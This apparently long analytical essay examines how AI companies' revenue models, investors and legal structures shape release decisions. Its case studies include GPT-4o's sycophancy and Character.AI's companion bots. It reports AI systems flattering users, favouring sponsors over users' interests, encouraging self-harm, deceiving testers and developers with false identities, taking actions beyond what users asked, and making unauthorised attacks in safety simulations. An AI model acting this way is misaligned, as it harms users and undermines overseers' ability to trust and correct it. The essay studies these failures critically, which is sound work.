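How much a company gains from an early or careless release depends partly on how it charges. OpenAI earns revenue from consumer subscriptions, business sales, API usage fees and advertising, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

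A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. The company therefore has no direct reason to prolong conversations, but it does need people to like the model enough to keep subscribing. This may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is misleading or against their interests, because people can enjoy the agreement without noticing that the advice was bad.

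Businesses can test a model before they buy, measure its errors and write their requirements into a contract. They will pay for code that runs and for data that stays private. The seller therefore has a strong reason to prevent harm to the buyer, but not necessarily to the buyer's customers or job applicants. The seller also has a reason to increase use, because API customers usually pay by the amount of text the model processes.

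Advertising revenue depends on how many people see or click on ads, so conversations about things to buy are especially valuable. Advertising also lets people who cannot afford a subscription use a better model, which adds to U in the worked example. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) modelled this trade-off for a single company that chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each of its plans. They assumed that ads make a model less useful to users and that a better model makes the ads more valuable.

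In Ji and colleagues' model, some users on fully ad-supported plans gain, because advertising pays for a service they would otherwise not get. Users on partly ad-supported plans lose, and so do subscribers who see no ads. The partly ad-supported plans become worse than they would be without advertising, so premium subscribers are less tempted to switch down, and the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues also found that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than a ban or no limit, because some ad revenue continues to fund the service.

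The model includes only one company, so its result for premium subscribers may not hold in a market where they can leave for a competitor. It also leaves out harm to people who do not use the chatbot. Still, it gives a reason to think that ads may not harm everyone who sees them, and that subscribers who pay to avoid ads may still be affected.

### Advertising in chatbots today

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. The ads appear below the answers, and OpenAI says it labels them clearly and they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, and Google shows them around and sometimes within the AI summaries in its search results. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, including product placements that users did not ask for. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial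 Intervention* (2026) compares these policies as the companies themselves describe them. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose ads across its other apps, as Ji and colleagues note.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the business had reached an annualised rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). An annualised rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year,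 so a rate calculated just after a shopping holiday probably overstates what OpenAI will earn.

Researchers' main objection is that a company paid by advertisers has a reason to give its users worse advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 23 models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor and then asking for help choosing a flight. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

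The experiment measured what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, and OpenAI says it does not ask ChatGPT to do so. A separate system chooses ChatGPT's ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The models tested are also about a year old. But the experiment does show that a single sentence in a model's instructions, which users would not see, could be enough to make it favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the study, reports that a short request from the user defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models, though that would help only people who suspect a problem and know what to type.

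A company that keeps advertisers from influencing its model's answers still has an incentive to train the model to encourage the kinds of conversation in which ads sell best. No published study has shown a company doing this, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

Privacy is another concern. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent conversation addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable pieces of conversations to Microsoft's analytics tool, Clarity. In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a similar study of 25 chatbots, more than 70% of the tracking traffic went to four companies, which could follow people across chatbots. Much of this tracking serves analytics or customer support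 and would exist without ads in the chat, but advertising makes the data worth more.

Privacy worries may also make the product less useful. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said ads would make them less willing to use personalised features. People who hold back details get worse advice, so some of the harm falls on the company too.

Critics also doubt that the companies' promises will last. At the launch, OpenAI reserved the right to add new ad formats and objectives. The technology writer John Battelle called this a "wide open hole" in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). In April, OpenAI began charging advertisers per click, so that they could compare results with Google's or Meta's. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026), Battelle argued that if ChatGPT did badly in that comparison, OpenAI would have "no choice but to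 modify its products". By late August, advertising agencies were complaining that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

The evidence on this point is mixed so far. In February OpenAI said that it matched ads to a user's current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. By the end of August it was choosing ads from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). That is a narrower use of personal data, the opposite of what Battelle expected, though ten months is a short time to judge an advertising business.

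### Pressure from investors

Investors increase the reward for releasing early because they pay for expected growth. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it went ahead with the offering in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Few companies of any size grow that fast, yet Mowshowitz called it "not good growth", and estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%.

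Anthropic had enough cash to postpone a model for a few months. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Although these payments will presumably be spread over many years, the company can meet them comfortably only if sales keep growing fast. Each delay is therefore more expensive for Anthropic than it would be for a company with few fixed costs.

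OpenAI has depended more heavily on new money. In September 2025 it expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, according to a Reuters report linked by Battelle. The Information describes OpenAI's expansion of ads in ChatGPT as an attempt to help cover AI costs. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors rising revenue.

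Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit with the public good. Delaware law requires Anthropic to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

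Public benefit corporation status matters most when directors want to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

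But the duty to balance leaves a board to decide how much weight each interest deserves. It does not require a company to delay a dangerous product, put safety before profit or meet any particular measure of public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. There is little relevant experience, because the other listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

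Anthropic has added its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders therefore have little power to force a release through a vote. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and reduce the wealth of the staff and founders who own stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the offering that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

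### What can make a company bear the cost

Four forces can raise the share of harm that a company bears: its reputation, legal liability, demanding business customers and staff who can leave.

Reputation best deters harmful releases when customers can see a harm, trace it to one product and switch to another. If an assistant deletes a client's files, the client will know whose assistant it was. Reputation does much less to deter misinformation, which may pass through thousands of people before it does damage, or harms to people who were never customers. Restraint can also hurt a company's reputation. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to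 delay purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, can cover people who are not customers. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright cases against model developers. They see these cases as early signs of which harms need research. But victims have to discover the harm, prove what caused it and lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, so a biased answer that costs a million people ten dollars each may never reach a court.

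Companies also hold much of the evidence of harm. Strauss and colleagues argue that the businesses best placed to discover harms from deployed models have financial reasons to play them down. In the worked example, research that proves a harm raises s, so a company may save money by not doing it. But a company that remains ignorant can also lose customers if the fault later becomes public, so this argument is strongest for harms that outsiders are unlikely to find.

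A company cannot pay more than it owns, which limits its liability for the largest harms. If the company in the example had only 60 to lose, s could never rise above 0.4, whatever a court ordered. Insurance can raise that limit, but Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. A share prospectus is for investors, so this is hardly surprising, but no equivalent document exists for the people who would bear the uninsured part of the harm.

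Business customers give companies a more dependable reason to be careful, at least about some things. *Meet the Father of Claude*, the investment firm InterCapital's profile of Anthropic, puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at between 42% and 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. It also lists Anthropic's corporate form and published safety research among its selling points to regulated industries. The firm may be too ready to believe Anthropic's account of its own appeal, and programmers may choose Claude simply because it writes good code. In either case, business customers pay for protection against their own losses, so a marketing firm that wants persuasive messages has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to manipulate people. Kreps also wonders whether American companies will relax their safeguards as they compete with open Chinese models that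 answer almost anything.

Staff can leave, and companies that pay their top researchers millions of dollars a year have good reason to keep them. The threat to leave is strongest when only a few people have the skills that rivals want, and many of those people object to the same decision. It is weaker when every rival behaves the same way, when a departing employee would give up valuable shares, or when only the most worried people go. In the last case, the company loses the employees most likely to argue for a delay, which makes the next decision easier.

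## What happened when warnings met commercial decisions?

Companies seldom publish their reasons for releasing or withholding a product, so arguments about their incentives usually lack direct evidence of how they decided. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 are better documented than most. They concern a chatbot that flattered its users, teenagers' attachment to artificial companions, the use of famous mathematical problems to test AI, and a model that OpenAI decided not to sell.

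### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of an OpenAI announcement. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

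Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants gave kinder feedback on writing the user claimed to like, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. The researchers also examined the human ratings that developers use in training, and found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A developer who rewards a model for pleasing people should therefore expect some flattery. Most of the researchers on each paper worked at Anthropic, so OpenAI had this warning more from a competitor's staff than from universities.

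OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them against several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

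OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch.

| Source of evidence | What OpenAI learned | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good | Supported the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Users seemed to like it | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers who talk to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Discounted |
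| A specific test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test | None |
| OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance | Nothing, because the research was not yet part of the launch process | None |

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured whether users liked the new version, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, so a model that had learned to flatter people would pass. The expert testers were the only people in the process likely to notice the problem, but their doubts were vague. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the encouraging test results than to these impressions and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

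OpenAI had little to gain from this one update, the latest of several routine changes to the model's personality and helpfulness. It had more to gain from making ChatGPT likeable enough to keep its subscribers. In the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), Strauss and his co-authors attribute the episode to competition for market share, which they believe pushes OpenAI past its own safety checks. They also report that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, disagrees and considers the episode an honest technical mistake. Lambert thinks OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people hooked, even at some cost to the business.

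Both could be right. A launch process can favour whatever users approve of without anyone at OpenAI wanting the model to flatter them. But there is no direct evidence that a rival's schedule affected the launch date. OpenAI's account does not mention competitors, but one would expect a company explaining its own mistake to leave them out whether or not they influenced the date. Strauss and his co-authors also go too far when they write that OpenAI thought it unnecessary to monitor such behaviour after release. The passage they quote is about tests before a launch, and OpenAI spent the two days after this launch watching early use and reading users' feedback.

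OpenAI responded quickly. On Sunday 27 April it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes its first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The fault was unusually easy to correct because users could see the flattery and post examples of it, and OpenAI had an older version ready. Users would not raise a similar outcry about a model that made them slightly more dependent over a year.

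### Companion chatbots and teenagers

That kind of dependence was the main worry about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, most of them made by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in November 2021. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Investors were paying largely for the prospect of a big audience, and offering companions that people miss when they are away is a good way to build one.

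In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues described a danger of companion chatbots in *Too human and not human enough*, a study of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. Some users had come to feel that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after. Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2024. In their survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That result relies on the students' own accounts and has no comparison group, but a company could reasonably cite it as a reason not to shut such a product down.

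In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the best-known experiment, a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the types of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

None of these studies followed teenagers on Character.AI, so they could not have shown how many of the company's young users were in danger. But they were good reason for the company to check, and it could have found out much more than any university because it had the users' conversations.

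In 2024 Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their staff went back to Google, which paid Character.AI $2.7 billion as part of the deal. Weeks later, Dupré reports, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she alleged that his long, intimate exchanges with the site's chatbots caused his death. More families later sued.

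Character.AI changed its product in stages. When Garcia's suit became public in October 2024, the company announced new protections, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. That December, it introduced a separate model for under-18s. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. On 29 October 2025, a day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month.

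The order of these events suggests that lawsuits and the threat of legislation influenced the company more than research did. Researchers had been describing emotional dependence for about two years before the first suit, and the company made its largest changes after it. But research may have contributed indirectly, because lawyers and legislators rely on it to argue that a harm was foreseeable. Nobody outside the company knows whether its staff had proposed the same changes earlier and been overruled.

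The early protections may not have worked well. In October 2026, a newly unredacted complaint by Kentucky's attorney general gave details of conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which Character.ai chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) notes that the company has since added safeguards and reports being unable to reproduce the behaviour. However, a journalist's brief test is weak evidence about something that may happen in one conversation in many thousands. The complaint also presents only one side's case, and no court has ruled on it.

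The parties settled Garcia's suit, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. Settlements compensate the people who sued, but they leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which in the US protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or finds a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Dupré also mentions revenue problems, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Bankruptcy generally halts private suits against a company, and people with claims have to join its other creditors.

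By then the founders had made their deal with Google. The prospect of a company eventually failing does little to deter people who can leave with their money before the claims arrive. Garcia tried to get around this by also suing the founders and Google, but without a verdict it remains unclear how far that approach would have succeeded.

### Mathematicians and the race to solve famous problems

In mathematics, the complaint was about damage to the profession. AI companies try their newest models on well-known unsolved problems and announce the solutions, which is valuable publicity. Most customers cannot judge a technical benchmark score, but they can understand that a machine has solved a problem experts had failed to solve for decades, and mathematicians can check the proof.

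In June 2026, a group of mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Harris (2026) explained in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that he had helped to write it because he thought companies' publicity, which journalists often repeat uncritically, was giving people a distorted picture of mathematics, whose main purpose is to expand human understanding.

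A stronger protest followed on 11 September, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, this was a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. One of the medallists, Tao (2026), invited others to add their names, and more than 7,000 people had done so a week later.

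The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems. They argue, as 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) sets out in detail, that solving problems was never the main goal, and that a solution is only a sign that somebody has understood something new. A famous problem is useful because mathematicians usually have to invent new ideas to solve it. It can then take decades of explaining those ideas in lectures, simplifying them and connecting them to other work before a graduate student or even an undergraduate can learn them.

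AI can produce correct answers that are no longer a sign of understanding. If companies train and promote models according to how many problems they solve, the models may produce many correct answers that teach people very little. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it.

The medallists also object that companies have announced some solutions before anyone had time to write them up properly, identify what was new or cite the mathematicians whose earlier work the model had used. This has led to disputes about credit and plagiarism. Finally, they worry about students' training, because professors set problems mainly so that students will develop by struggling with them, and instant answers remove that struggle.

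Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) that some companies care only about solving an open problem and neglect the work of understanding the solution. Han Woo Park, a social scientist at Yeungnam University, told the same site that the declaration was no reason to exclude AI from scholarship. In Park's view, AI's results can be part of research as long as people check, interpret and take responsibility for them.

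The most direct reply from inside a company came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding many times, from geometric constructions to algebra to proofs that depend on computers. The existing proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with whole communities of mathematicians having to interpret what an AI system produces.

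Nguyen has a good answer to the view that one person must be able to hold a whole proof in mind. His example is less helpful on speed. Mathematicians have spent decades simplifying and rewriting the classification, and the medallists complain that companies leave no time for such slow work. He also does not address credit or the training of students, at least in the main part of his argument. He wrote under his own name, so his reply does not commit Google to anything.

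Medallists also disagreed among themselves. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, declined to sign and published his reasons on his blog. The signatories, like the companies, have a stake in the outcome, though that does not make their argument wrong. People in their profession earn reputations by solving hard problems, and a machine that solves those problems first threatens their reputations as well as the students.

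It is hard to tell how much harm the companies have done. Nobody has measured whether mathematics students are learning less, and anyone can build on a correct solution once it is public, whatever the company's motive for finding it. The complaint about credit is the easiest to check, because a reader can compare a proof with the earlier papers it should have cited. It would also be the easiest to fix, because a company would lose little by waiting a few more weeks to announce a result, unless a rival was about to announce the same one.

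Mathematicians have few ways to force a change. They are a tiny share of AI companies' customers and would struggle to sue anyone over a badly timed announcement. But they have some influence, because a company's solution to a problem impresses the public only if mathematicians confirm that it is correct and that the problem mattered.

### The model that OpenAI held back

By contrast, on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This time the warning came from the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

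By cancelling a new model, OpenAI gave up a product that could carry out more complex tasks with less help and was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before DevDay, its event for software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

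The decision also fitted a pattern that began in the summer. In August OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, OpenAI risked falling behind its closest rival while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks and held back some larger ones for longer while it raised its security requirements. It restarted the largest of them on 28 August.

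Several other motives, including a shortage of computing power, could have made caution more attractive. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan earlier in September because of heavy use of the existing Astra model. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product that would attract more of them.

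Politics may have mattered too. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Companies were under pressure to take responsibility for what their models did, and a recent example of restraint would have been useful at the White House.

Jackson takes seriously the cynical suspicion that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way to advertise its power, but doubts it. One reason is that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety, and OpenAI must have known that, so such a warning would have been a poor way to excite the stock market.

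The faults also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, because they would have hurt its paying customers. This makes the decision weaker evidence that the company would wait to protect outsiders. A harder test would be a model that served its customers well and harmed only other people.

Jain's explanation may be true even if OpenAI also had these motives, since companies often do the right thing for more than one reason. Jain's account of the test results is specific and embarrassing for a company about to face its developers, which makes it more credible. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what score was good enough, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

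OpenAI treated a model already on sale differently. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version customers were using, had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also invented false identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI held back the new model but kept selling GPT-6 Astra. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because the two sets of tests were different, but withdrawing a model that businesses already depend on costs far more than postponing a new one.

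OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions while it tried to correct the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks longer than planned for a new version. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It describes three stages of protection: isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them internally, and guarding against misuse once customers have them.

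Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was the company's to make. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business were all behind and had strong reasons to release whatever they had. A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide to hold the model back because it had created it. This is roughly true in practice, but it does not answer Jackson's argument that governments should have the power to decide.

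### How common are such decisions?

These episodes are not a reliable guide to whether companies usually ignore warnings or are learning to heed them, because people hear about some decisions much more often than others. Journalists and lawyers find out when a company ignores a warning and users are obviously hurt, but usually nobody outside the company knows when a manager reads a tester's note and delays a launch by two weeks. Harm spread thinly over millions of people may also never come to light, and a company that wants credit for its caution can publicise the decisions that make it look good.

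Two invented industries show how badly this can mislead. In each, staff raise 1,000 serious warnings.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that managers ignore | 100 | 600 |
| Ignored warnings that become public | 30 | 12 |
| Warnings that managers heed | 900 | 400 |
| Heeded warnings that become public | 9 | 40 |
| **Share ignored, among public cases** | **77%** | **23%** |
| **True share ignored** | **10%** | **60%** |

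Managers in industry A are careful, but the press often reports their failures. Managers in industry B ignore most warnings, yet the public mainly hears about their restraint, because the resulting harm is hard to see and they announce one in ten of their good decisions. Anyone who judged by the public cases would wrongly conclude that managers in industry B are more careful.

A well-documented case can still disprove a claim that something always or never happens. OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o shows that companies don't always listen to their testers, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that at least one has postponed a valuable product for safety. Cases can also show how a failure happens, such as when an A/B test rewards the same flattery that training did. This could happen at any company that trains and tests its models on users' approval, but individual cases don't show how often it does.

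Answering this question would require a list of launches chosen without regard to how they turned out. An auditor could pick launches at random from a company's files, read what testers wrote before each one, and only then look at what managers decided and what happened to users. The files might still be incomplete, because staff who expect an outsider to read their warnings may stop writing them down.

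## Do companies and universities study different harms?

Outsiders can't see most launch decisions, but they can count the papers that companies publish. If profit steers companies away from studying certain harms, their papers should cover those harms less often than university papers do. Strauss and colleagues, who found that company papers receive more citations than academic ones, made the most direct comparison of topics. They drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

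### How the count worked

Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers from OpenAlex, a free database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so they added research from both companies' websites.

A keyword filter for work on safety and reliability, using words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model checked the rest and rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted each of these into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment.

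Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half of the paper and half of its citations. The figures below use these divided counts, which total 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

A separate keyword search covered all the papers, including those outside the safety group. The keywords were linked to high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, and to harms such as misinformation and manipulation.

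### What the papers cover

Only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) dealt with any of these uses or harms. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 26 more such papers in just over five years. The companies' papers, though fewer, drew roughly as many citations in total as the universities' papers.

Companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety and reliability as a whole than universities did, about 16% compared with 12%. Most of that work concerned alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

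The gap also varies by topic. These rates come from dividing the number of papers on each topic by each side's total:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% (24) | 0.8% (28) |
| Medicine | 0.6% (9) | 1.5% (53) |
| Finance | 0.6% (9) | 1.0% (36) |
| Misinformation | 0.5% (8) | 1.5% (53) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 0.5% (7) | 0.4% (15) |
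| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 0.4% (6) | 0.4% (16) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.3% (5) | 0.4% (16) |
| Copyright | 0.1% (2) | 0.1% (3) |

Universities study medicine and misinformation much more than companies do, while companies study accuracy much more. Those three differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The others could easily be due to chance, especially with so few papers.

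### Do companies study the faults their customers notice?

The figures for accuracy and misinformation suggest that companies and universities study different harms. A company has good reason to study coding errors because broken code drives customers away, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who aren't its customers. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect with its need to sell secure cloud services.

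Medicine and finance fit this theory less well. Hospitals and banks are wealthy customers with strict regulators, and they would notice a wrong dose or account balance. Universities may lead on medicine because some have medical schools, whose doctors write papers about their own work.

Sycophancy is also hard for the theory to explain, because users often enjoy it. A company that studied only complaints would ignore it. Yet companies and universities wrote about persuasion, sycophancy and addiction at almost the same rate, and Anthropic researchers wrote much of the best-known work on sycophancy. Customers' complaints probably explain some of the work on accuracy, but they don't explain the other results in the table well.

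### What the count misses

The keywords are a rough way to find research on harm. A paper counts as medical if its title or abstract mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, even if it only describes a new tool for doctors. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety and reliability research, so the 4% and 6% figures include many papers that are not about harm.

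The search also missed relevant papers. Its terms for behavioural harms included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but nothing about loneliness, attachment or companionship. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper in this group covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, but a study of emotional attachment that used none of the search terms would not have been in the group. The count ended in March 2025, the same month that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released their trial of chatbot use and loneliness, so the figures don't show whether companies took up the subject afterwards.

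Using a language model to sort the papers adds more uncertainty. The model received only titles and abstracts and could assign each paper to just one category, so some work on sycophancy was classified under alignment instead of risks after deployment. Strauss and colleagues also name different OpenAI models for the same task in different parts of their paper, which makes the sorting harder to repeat.

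Some important papers are missing. Strauss and colleagues did not collect research from Meta's website, and they credited Meta with only 64 papers, the same number as the much smaller OpenAI. They also lacked the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. It had about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. They left out system cards too, in which companies report their tests of a particular model, often including tests for persuasion and other dangerous abilities.

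Their data show that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, which covers a much wider range of institutions, estimates that AI preprints written only by industry researchers roughly doubled in the same year. Google DeepMind may have been unusual, since it had begun to hold back some research for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competitive reason to hold back research, so gaps in the database may explain part of the decline.

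Companies also study their products without publishing the results, so a company with a low publication count on a harm may still know a great deal about it.

### What newer counts add

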